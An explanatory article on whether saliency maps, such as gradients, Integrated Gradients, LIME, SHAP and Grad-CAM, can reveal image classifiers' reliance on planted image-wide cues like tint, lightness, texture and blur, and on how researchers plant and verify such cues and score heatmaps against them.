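# Saliency maps and planted image-wide cues such as color, texture and blur

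## What is an image-wide cue, and how do heatmaps explain a classifier?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, healthy or diseased. A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is a second picture that scores each pixel or region of the first for its part in the classifier's output. Developers use heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on the right features. Some wrong features occupy one spot, like a watermark in a corner. Others are image-wide cues, which are properties of the whole image such as tint, brightness, texture or sharpness. It is much less obvious how a heatmap could show these, because it scores individual locations. Researchers study this problem by training a classifier to rely on an image-wide cue and then inspecting its heatmaps.

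### A tint as a shortcut

Suppose a specialist clinic and a general practice each supply 1,000 photographs of skin to train a classifier to detect a disease. At the clinic, 80% of the patients have the disease, compared with 10% at the general practice. The clinic's camera also gives every photograph a faint warm tint. A classifier that ignored the skin and labeled every warm picture "diseased" and every other picture "healthy" would get 800 of the clinic's photographs and 900 of the general practice's right, or 85% overall. Training favors whatever lowers the error, and the tint is present in every picture from the clinic and easier to compute than the outline of a lesion.

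Testing on new photographs from the same two clinics would not expose the problem, since the tint would still predict the disease. But if the specialist clinic replaced its camera, the tint rule would call all its patients healthy and be right for one in five of them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this kind of decision rule a "shortcut": it does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. Their toy example is a set of pictures of stars and moons that can be told apart equally well by at least three rules: the object's shape, its position in the frame, or the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The white-pixel count is an image-wide cue in about its simplest form, since it amounts to the picture's overall brightness.

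The clinics are invented, but real models have learned similar cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. Unlike a metal token, a scanner's signature may well have no specific location in the image.

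### Cues with a place and cues without one

A precise way to draw the contrast comes from Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* Write $q(m, x)$ for the image $x$ after some change $m$. The effective region of the change is the set of pixels it alters:

$$\phi(x) = \{\, i : [q(m,x)]_i \neq x_i \,\}$$

For a watermark this is a small patch. For a tint it is typically every pixel in the image.

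Image-wide cues differ from a watermark in more than size. Covering the watermark removes the cue, but covering any quarter of a tinted photograph leaves the tint in the other three quarters, because the tint is an average over pixels and no particular pixel is essential to it. Brightness works the same way. Texture statistics describe how the values of neighboring pixels vary together, as in a grain or a pattern of stripes, wherever the pattern falls in the frame. Blur removes fine detail, which makes neighboring pixels more alike. Standard networks rely heavily on texture even when no one has planted a texture cue. Geirhos and colleagues show that such networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

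Some cues fall between objects and image-wide properties, such as blur applied only to the edges of a photograph or a hue shift in a single stripe. These region-limited cues are still properties rather than objects, but they have boundaries, so a mask can mark the changed pixels. Much of the available evidence concerns region-limited cues, and extending it to a tint that covers the whole image requires some caution.

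### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes how a standard convolutional network processes these numbers. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer before. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly it responded at each position. A rectifier, or ReLU, then sets negative responses to zero, and some layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest response in each neighborhood. Early filters respond to edges and colors, later ones to textures and eventually to things like dog faces.

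The final layers turn the feature maps into a score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}}$$

Many networks average each of the last feature maps over all positions before computing the class scores. This makes a tint very easy to learn, because a network can detect a warm tint by averaging the output of a filter that responds weakly to warm pixels everywhere.

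Methods for drawing heatmaps fall into three families: some differentiate the classifier's score, some alter the image, and some use the feature maps from late layers. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an explainer from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), instead sorts methods by whether their values measure sensitivity to small changes or divide the whole output among the inputs. Methods in the same family can differ in this respect.

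### Gradient methods

The plain gradient is the oldest and simplest of these methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$, where the size of each weight obviously measures how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. So the heatmap at row $i$ and column $j$ is

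$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

where $k$ runs over the three color channels. One backward pass through the network (backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses) gives all the derivatives at once. A high value means that a tiny change to this pixel would move the score a lot. It does not mean that the pixel's present value produced the score.

Plain gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the derivative fluctuates sharply over changes too small for a person to see, and their remedy is to average it over many noisy copies of the image:

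$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the image's range of pixel values, and saw little visible change beyond 50 copies.

A different trouble is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

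$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class. In the example, the formula assigns $x$ a contribution of 1, as it should. In general, the contributions sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the heatmap divides up the whole difference between the image's output and the baseline's. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral well enough. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero, whatever the network does with it.

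Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through only where the unit's input was positive on the way forward. The older deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus lets it through only where the signal coming back is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, require both:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}(a^{l} > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(R^{l+1} > 0)\,R^{l+1}$$

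where $a^l$ is the unit's forward input and $R$ the signal traveling backward. The pictures come out much sharper, but the result is no longer a true gradient of anything.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. This method also works backward through the layers, but it passes back shares of the classifier's score. In its basic form, each unit splits its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

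### Perturbation methods

A more direct approach is to change the image and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus slide a gray square across the picture and record the probability of the correct class at each position. Where the probability drops, the square is hiding something the classifier needed. Written as a heatmap, with $x^{(p)}$ for the image with the square at position $p$, this is

$$M(p) = P_c(x) - P_c(x^{(p)})$$

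The method requires many runs of the network but no access to its internals. Because it hides one patch at a time, it can miss evidence that appears in two places at once.

LIME hides many patches together. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cut the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They then make a large number of copies, each with a random selection of superpixels grayed out, and run the classifier $f$ on all of them. A list of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which superpixels survive in the copy $z$. Finally they fit a linear model to the results by choosing weights $w$ that minimize

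$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and only a limited number of weights may differ from zero. The weight of each superpixel is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues were candid that this vocabulary has limits, and their example happens to be a tint: if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain it.

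SHAP borrows an idea from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of an input as the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set $S$. Reveal the features one by one, note how much each changes the expected output when its turn comes, and average over every possible order. For $M$ features this gives

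$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every subset of the other features, and thousands of pixels have too many subsets to compute, so all practical methods estimate it. One of them, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a particular weighting.

GradientSHAP is another, and it straddles two families. It takes its target from SHAP and its machinery from the gradient methods. It draws a baseline at random from a set of background images, picks a random point on the line from that baseline to the image, multiplies the gradient there by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and averages over many draws:

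$$\phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. It estimates true SHAP values only under simplifying assumptions, such as features that vary independently. Zhou and colleagues use GradientSHAP, with their whole test set as background, wherever they report results for "SHAP", so those results come from a gradient method.

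Even well-regarded methods can disagree on a trivial case. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley calculation gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

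### Class activation maps

The last family skips the pixels and reads the network's late feature maps, which still have a rough spatial layout. Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in 2016 for networks that average each final feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions and then take a weighted sum. In such a network the score, leaving aside a constant, is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

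The quantity in the large brackets is the heatmap: one number per position, and the score is simply their average. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, extends the idea to networks without that final averaging step. It replaces the weights with averaged gradients and discards negative values:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

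Zhou and colleagues test a ResNet-34, on which Grad-CAM reduces to CAM. The heatmaps are coarse because the network's last feature maps measure only 7 by 7 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Software stretches that grid over the image, so the heatmaps look like soft blobs.

### Reading a map, and why experimenters plant cues

An inspector who already suspects a particular artifact doesn't need a heatmap. Zhou and colleagues point out that the inspector can run the classifier on pairs of images with and without the artifact and compare the outputs. Heatmaps are for finding artifacts nobody thought of. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a trained model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. She draws heatmaps for some X-rays and compares the bright areas with what a radiologist would look at. If the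 bright areas are concentrated on the tag, she has found the fault. The same procedure is harder with the warm-tinted skin photographs, because she has to use a pattern of bright areas to identify a property that isn't located in any particular area.

A heatmap's appearance also depends on how the software displays the pixel scores. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of a map almost black unless the software caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile. Another common step, taking absolute values, makes maps of everyday objects clearer but removes the sign, which shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the classifier's score.

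If the map highlights the lesion, the classifier may really use the lesion, or it may use the tint and the heatmap is wrong. With ordinary data there is usually no way to tell, since the shortcuts we want to find are by definition unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of confused the faults of the model with the faults of the explanation method. Smilkov and colleagues, lacking any ground truth, judged maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object of interest. That standard is unsuitable here, because a map that highlights the lesion scores well even when the classifier uses the tint.

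Planting a cue solves this problem. The experimenters add a feature to the training images so that it predicts the label, confirm that the trained model depends on it, and only then draw the heatmaps. If the maps fail to show the cue, the fault lies with the maps or with the person reading them. Confirming the model's dependence is essential because a model can ignore a planted cue and classify images by the object instead.

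Zhou and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues both limit themselves to cues that change only part of the image, because the heatmap can then be checked against the changed pixels. With a tint over the whole photograph, experimenters can establish that the classifier relies on the tint and still not know which pixels the heatmap should highlight.

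## How do experimenters make a model rely on a cue and confirm that it does?

Adding a tint to every picture of one class is easy, but a model trained on those pictures may not rely on the tint, because the object itself, such as a lesion or a bird, also predicts the label. Experimenters can make the object useless for predicting the label, or they can leave it alone and measure how much the model's answers change when the cue changes.

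### Scrambling the labels

Zhou and colleagues weaken the link between the bird in a picture and the picture's label. Their pictures come from pairs of bird species that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern. Each picture keeps its true label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the label of the other species. The experimenters then add a cue that follows the new label. For example, they might blur the edges of every picture now labeled "positive" and leave the "negative" ones alone. Every blurred picture is then labeled positive, whichever bird it shows.

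Consider the best a model could do without the cue. Even if it recognized the species perfectly, it would know only the old label. It could answer with the species it sees and be right with probability $r$, or always give the opposite answer and be right with probability $1-r$. No other strategy has a higher expected accuracy than the better of these two, so the ceiling is

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

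A model whose expected accuracy is above $p^*$ must be getting information from the cue. (With more than two classes, a matrix gives the probability of changing each label into each other label, and its largest entry bounds the accuracy.)

At $r = 0.5$ the labels are coin flips and the ceiling is 50%. Memorizing the training pictures doesn't help, because the test pictures have coin flips of their own. A model could still get lucky on a small test set. The probability that a model without the cue gets at least a fraction $p$ of $N$ test pictures right is at most

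$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

Zhou and colleagues have 100 test pictures of each species, so $N = 200$, and 95% accuracy means at least 190 correct answers. About $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ of the $2^{200} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}$ possible patterns of right and wrong answers have 190 or more right. The probability of scoring this well by guessing is therefore about $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

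Planting a cue sometimes fails even under these conditions. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks from random starting weights, each on one pair of species and one of five cues: blurred edges, a dimmed center, a vertical stripe of shifted hue, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. Only 70% of the networks passed 95% accuracy, and they used just those in their main test of heatmaps.

Coin-flip labels are also unrealistic, since real objects do predict their labels. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained another 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, all of which passed 95% accuracy. But as $r$ rises, high accuracy becomes weaker evidence that a model uses the cue. At $r = 0.7$, an accuracy of 95% still shows that the model uses the cue, though it may use the bird as well. At $r = 0.9$, a model that recognized the species perfectly and ignored the cue would reach 95% on 200 pictures about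 0.8% of the time. At $r = 1$, the same model would reach 100%, so accuracy can't show whether a model uses the cue.

For these mixed cases, the experimenters divide the credit with Shapley values. The two players are the pixels inside the effective region and the pixels outside it, and the winnings are the accuracy above 50%. Write $p$ for the model's accuracy on whole pictures. The cue identifies the label perfectly, so the calculation gives the region by itself an accuracy of $p$ too. The pixels outside can reach at most $r$. The region's share of the credit is then

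$$\bar{v} \geq \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

which is $1.5 - r$ for a perfect model. This means all the credit at $r = 0.5$ and at least 80% at $r = 0.7$. At $r = 1$ it still means at least half, which is odd, because a model trained on true labels could ignore the cue completely. The source of the trouble is that the calculation measures what the pixels reveal about the label, whether or not the model uses it. Zhou and colleagues call part of the definition counterintuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. Of their settings, only $r = 0.5$ takes away the competing information in the bird.

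### Adding the cue to one class

Adebayo and colleagues keep the true labels and add a cue to the training images of one class. In one task, a model sorts hand X-rays into five age groups, and they paste a hospital's tag onto only the pre-puberty X-rays. They do the same with vertical stripes and with a blurred background, and repeat the experiment on knee X-rays graded for arthritis and on photographs of ten dog breeds.

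To check whether a model has learned the cue, they take images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the cue's class. They add the cue and count how many images move to that class. Write $f(x)$ for the class the model predicts, $j$ for the cue's class, and $q(c, x)$ for the image $x$ after the addition of cue $c$. The spurious score is

$$SC_{c,j} = P\bigl(f(q(c,x)) = j \,\bigm|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

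Suppose a model assigns 40 of 200 untagged X-rays to the pre-puberty group. The score excludes those 40 because they can't move to a group they are already in. If adding the tag makes the model assign 144 of the other 160 to the pre-puberty group, the score is 144/160, or 0.9.

A model with a score above 0.85 counts as reliant on the cue. A "normal" model must score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class, and a model in between belongs to neither group. The condition on normal models matters because a pasted tag or a blur can change the predictions of a network that never learned it as a shortcut. Blur, for instance, removes detail that such a network may need. If adding the cue leaves most of a normal model's predictions unchanged, the cue doesn't push images toward class $j$ by itself.

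The two versions of each image differ only in the cue, so a high score is good causal evidence that the cue can override the rest of the picture. It doesn't show that the model has stopped using the bones, because the tag can't help it distinguish between the four age groups that never carried it, such as infants and adults. The model may also recognize a pre-puberty hand correctly without the tag. A heatmap that highlights both the tag and the bones could therefore be accurate.

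Reliance can also be a matter of degree. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a series of classifiers trained with a colored block, one color per class, in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on to 100% of the training images. A gap between two accuracies indicates reliance. The gap is close to zero when no training image has a block and widens as blocks become more common. On a set of celebrity portraits, accuracy on clean images had collapsed by the time every training image had a block. Planting a cue in every training image may therefore make a model much more dependent on it than the partial correlations expected in ordinary data would.

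### Changing what the cue predicts

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, use lightness as a cue that covers the whole image, unlike the cues described so far, which cover only part of it. They take 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, convert each to hue, lightness and saturation, and adjust the lightness values to match a chosen distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average lightness is one third for a dark picture, one half for a neutral one and two thirds for a light one.

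They build three training sets from the same photographs:

- In confounded training, half the animals are dark and half the vehicles are light. The other pictures are neutral.
- In balanced training, a quarter of each class is dark, a quarter is light and the rest is neutral, so lightness does not predict the class.
- In baseline training, every picture is neutral.

The experimenters then test each kind of model on all three kinds of pictures. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other. Here, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Each figure is an average over five models on each of five random splits of the data.

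| Training | Confounded test | Balanced test | Baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Balanced | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Baseline | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The model from confounded training loses more than 32 points when lightness stops predicting the class, while the other two models barely change, which is strong evidence that it relies on lightness. In a similar experiment, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark, and the drop was smaller, from 92.3 to 79.0.

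But the top row also shows that the model has learned what animals and vehicles look like. On neutral pictures, where lightness doesn't help, it still reaches 87.0, less than 3 points behind the model trained without the cue. Lightness alone also can't explain its best score of 96.8. Half the animals and half the vehicles in the confounded test set are equally neutral, so a model that ranked pictures only as dark, neutral or light would reach 87.5. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the information in the objects, and that they cannot rule out that heatmaps of some images attribute at least as much to the objects as to the cue.

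The same model looks very different in the second and third columns because the baseline test removes the cue, while the balanced test also includes dark vehicles and light animals, in which the cue points to the wrong class. The cat with an elephant's skin that Geirhos and colleagues used as evidence that networks rely on texture similarly forces a choice between shape and texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to such forced choices and instead measures how much a network's performance suffers when shape, texture or color is suppressed. By this test, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, though models for medical images depend more on color and models for remote sensing more on texture. A network can follow texture whenever texture and shape disagree and still do fairly well without texture, so it is worth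 running both tests for a planted cue.

### What balanced training controls for

The comparison needs balanced training as well as baseline training. A baseline model has never seen a dark or light picture, so if its heatmaps change on such pictures, the cause may simply be novelty. Balanced training exposes the model to the same range of lightness without making lightness a clue to the class.

It also shows that the word "use" is ambiguous. A white van looks gray in a darkened photograph. A model that first estimates the overall lightness can correct for it and recognize the van more easily, even though lightness does not favor either class. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the answer by itself but makes another feature more informative. Clark and colleagues argue that a model may use a balanced cue in this way, and that "correcting"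 the model would be unnecessary and might make it worse. An inspector would then be mistaken to take a heatmap that correctly highlights the cue as a sign of a shortcut.

The same point slightly weakens the guarantee from coin-flip labels. Zhou and colleagues' claim that pixels outside the effective region cannot contribute to high accuracy seems a little too strong for a cue like the dimmed center. A model can judge whether the center is unusually dark by comparing it with the surroundings, even though the surroundings alone carry no information about the label. The bird's species is still useless for predicting the label at $r = 0.5$, but pixels outside the region might deserve some score.

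### Relabeling a few restyled pictures

Changing a much smaller share of the training pictures can be enough to plant a texture cue. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) use a ResNet-50, a standard network, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They restyle 1 in every 3,000 training pictures by style transfer, which gives a picture the texture of another while roughly keeping its layout. They relabel each restyled picture as a target class and train the network for two more passes over the data. To test whether the network relies on the texture, they restyle validation pictures in the same way and count how many it assigns to the target class.

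| Texture | Pictures it should work on | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jaguar | Any | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Jellybeans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |

The experimenters picked the target classes at random, so there is no obvious reason for an untouched network to classify jaguar-patterned pictures as vizslas. High success rates are therefore convincing evidence that the planting worked. The success rate resembles the spurious score, but the spurious score excludes images that the model already assigns to the target, and the success rate doesn't come with that rule. Wood grain would fall just short of the 0.85 threshold.

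The last two triggers depend on the object as well as the texture. Casper and colleagues restyled pictures of piggy banks with a jellybean texture and relabeled them. For each one, they also gave the same texture to a picture from another class and kept its label. The texture alone therefore doesn't determine the label. The network has to detect both the jellybeans and the piggy bank, and a correct explanation would have to include both.

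For the other two triggers, the texture is enough, but the network can still recognize objects. Casper and colleagues planted twelve triggers in total, including small patches and ordinary objects, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points. A style trigger seems to override what the network had learned rather than replace it. Restyling also damages the object's own texture, which may make the override easier.

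Textures worked far more often as triggers than ordinary objects. A fork in the picture, planted as a trigger for "cicada", worked only 30.8% of the time, and the best of the four objects worked 42.8% of the time. Casper and colleagues caution that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so finding one may be much easier than finding a fault that a model learned from ordinary data.

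### Two traps in earlier benchmarks

Before Zhou and colleagues scrambled labels, other researchers had tried to establish what a correct heatmap should highlight by controlling objects and backgrounds. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network they trained told empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, and they concluded that an ideal heatmap would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone. Either the animal or the background was enough for the model to answer, so the 97% accuracy did not show that it relied only on the background.

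Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects into photographs of ten kinds of scene. In one experiment, a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, which made it a perfect clue. When they removed the dog, the network's accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%, so the dog mattered, but the network could often do without it. Yang and Kim tested only relative importance, meaning that a dog that appears in one kind of scene should get a higher score than a dog that appears in all ten. Zhou and colleagues also object to tests that erase part of a picture, because a network may fail on the altered images simply because they are unfamiliar, whether or not it needed the missing part.

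Even if a model did rely on the background alone, the mask that marks the "correct" pixels could be misleading. The bird-and-dog experiment used a mask of the background with the animal cut out, but a bamboo forest with a dog-shaped hole in it still reveals that there was a dog. A model could use the animal's outline and its heatmap would still get a perfect score, which is supposed to show that the model ignores the animal. Blur can cause the same problem if it stops exactly at the object's edge. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using circles, stripes and rectangles, whose borders are unrelated to the bird's shape.

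The other trap is that a model can use the absence of a cue. Suppose every positive picture has a watermark along the top edge and every negative picture has one along the bottom. A model could look only at the top and answer "negative" whenever it finds nothing there. For a negative picture, the correct heatmap would then highlight the empty top edge, and a benchmark that checked only the bottom watermark would mark it wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the union of the effective regions of all the changes $m_1, \dots, m_L$ that any class might receive:

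$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_{l=1}^{L} \phi_l(x)$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of pixels that change $m_l$ would alter in image $x$. The same rule covers the simpler case in which one class has a watermark and the other has none, since the places where a watermark could have been belong to the region in both. It applies to a tint too. If only the diseased skin has a warm tint, a model may call a photograph healthy because the warmth is missing, and that absence extends over every pixel of the photograph.

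## What would a correct heatmap of an image-wide cue look like?

A calculation on a tiny image shows what standard methods do with a tint when they work exactly as designed.

### A tint over four pixels

Take an image of four pixels in a row, with red values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The first two pixels are the object and the last two are the background. The model responds only to the average amount of red:

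$$F(x) = \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{4} = 0.55$$

A small change to any pixel's red value changes the output by a quarter as much, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies that gradient by each pixel's red value.

| | Object | Object | Background | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
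| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The contributions in the last row add up to the expected 0.55. The object gets 0.45 of that, or 82%, although it fills only half the image. Blacking out one pixel at a time gives the same numbers, because the model is a simple sum.

Both heatmaps are correct by their own definitions. The flat map shows that the output responds equally to a small change at any pixel, and the other shows that redder pixels add more compared with a black image. An inspector would probably find no bright area to interpret in the flat map, but take the other as evidence that the model recognizes the object. A model that used only the object, by averaging the red of the first two pixels, would get contributions of 0.45, 0.45, 0 and 0. Its map would differ from the tint model's only in the faint background.

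The 82% depends on the picture as much as on the model. If all four pixels had a red value of 0.55, the model would give the same output, and Integrated Gradients would produce a flat map too.

### Where a model looks and what it measures there

Neither heatmap shows that the model measures redness, partly because of how the scores are displayed. The derivatives for green and blue are zero, so the raw scores do single out red. But the formula of Simonyan and colleagues keeps only the largest value across the three color channels, and Clark and colleagues average the channels, so neither map shows which channel the scores came from.

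Even a map of the red channel alone would be ambiguous. Consider a second model that measures contrast, as the variance of the red values around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}(x_i - \bar{x})^2 = 0.1225$$

Making every pixel redder by the same amount would not change this model's output. Its gradient is 0.175 at the object pixels and −0.175 at the background pixels, and its Integrated Gradients contributions are 0.07875 and −0.0175. Software often takes absolute values and rescales the brightness, which makes both heatmaps identical to the tint model's. The match is exact only because the two red values are equally far from the mean, but it shows that two models can measure different things and have the same heatmap.

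Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe this as the difference between "where" and "what". In one of their examples, a network identifies a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, and the heatmap highlights its black eye and a red stripe on its head. The map can't show whether the color or the shape of these parts mattered. They address this by drawing a separate heatmap for each of the network's internal channels, next to sample images in which that channel matters most. For the flicker, one channel's samples were all red, and the most important channel responded to a dotted texture. A person still has to work out what the samples have in common.

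Rudin makes the same complaint more bluntly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that a user can know which part of an image a network uses without knowing what the network does with it.

Some of the loss comes from giving each pixel a single score. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) argue that important information is lost when a method reduces the interactions between inputs to one number per input. They tested this on small logical datasets, but the argument also applies to texture and contrast, which are relations between pixels. The effect of changing one pixel depends on the other pixels in the contrast model but not in the tint model, so the two models could be distinguished by scoring pairs of pixels.

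Another option is to score something other than pixels. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, rewrite the image as wavelet coefficients, each of which measures a pattern of a certain size at a certain place. Coarse coefficients describe large areas and fine ones describe small differences between neighbors. If $z$ stands for the coefficients and $\mathcal{W}^{-1}$ for the step that turns them back into an image, the gradient map becomes

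$$\left|\frac{\partial F(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z))}{\partial z}\right|$$

In a photograph of an elephant, wavelet coefficients separate fine skin texture from the contours and coarse edges at the same spot. For the four pixels, the simplest wavelets give one coefficient for the overall level of red and three for differences between pixels. The tint model's gradient is entirely on the overall-level coefficient, while the contrast model's gradient is entirely on one of the difference coefficients, so their maps no longer look alike.

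### Scores that compare a heatmap with a mask

To test heatmaps on many images, experimenters need a number for how well a map matches the planted cue. Zhou and colleagues use the attribution percentage, the share of the total absolute score that falls inside the effective region $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(\phi) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \phi} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. If only the cue predicts the label, an accurate model's heatmap should have an attribution percentage close to 100%, whatever the size of the region. For a map of random scores, the percentage roughly equals the region's share of the image, so Zhou and colleagues plot the attribution percentage against that share. A result of 70% is very good for a stripe that covers 10% of the image but worse than random for a region that covers 80%.

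As the region grows, the gap between a random map's score and a perfect map's score shrinks. A tint covers the whole image, so the numerator and the denominator are the same sum and every heatmap scores 100%, including one that highlights a single pixel and one made for a different model.

Adjusting for the region's size doesn't help. Clark and colleagues make this adjustment for their watermark, with a score called relative importance on watermark:

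$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{W}} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of watermark pixels and $a_i$ is the absolute score of pixel $i$, averaged over the color channels. A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels score no higher than the average pixel. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels (12%), so a value of 2 means that it receives 24% of the total score, and the highest possible value is about 8.3. The value is always 1 for a cue that covers the whole image.

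Some explanations select a set of features instead of scoring them all. For these, Zhou and colleagues use precision, the share of selected features that belong to the cue, and recall, the share of the cue's features that the explanation selects. They apply these measures to text. Applied to a tint, precision is always 1 because every pixel belongs to the cue, and recall is $k/D$ for any selection of $k$ of the image's $D$ pixels. Neither measure depends on which pixels the explanation selects.

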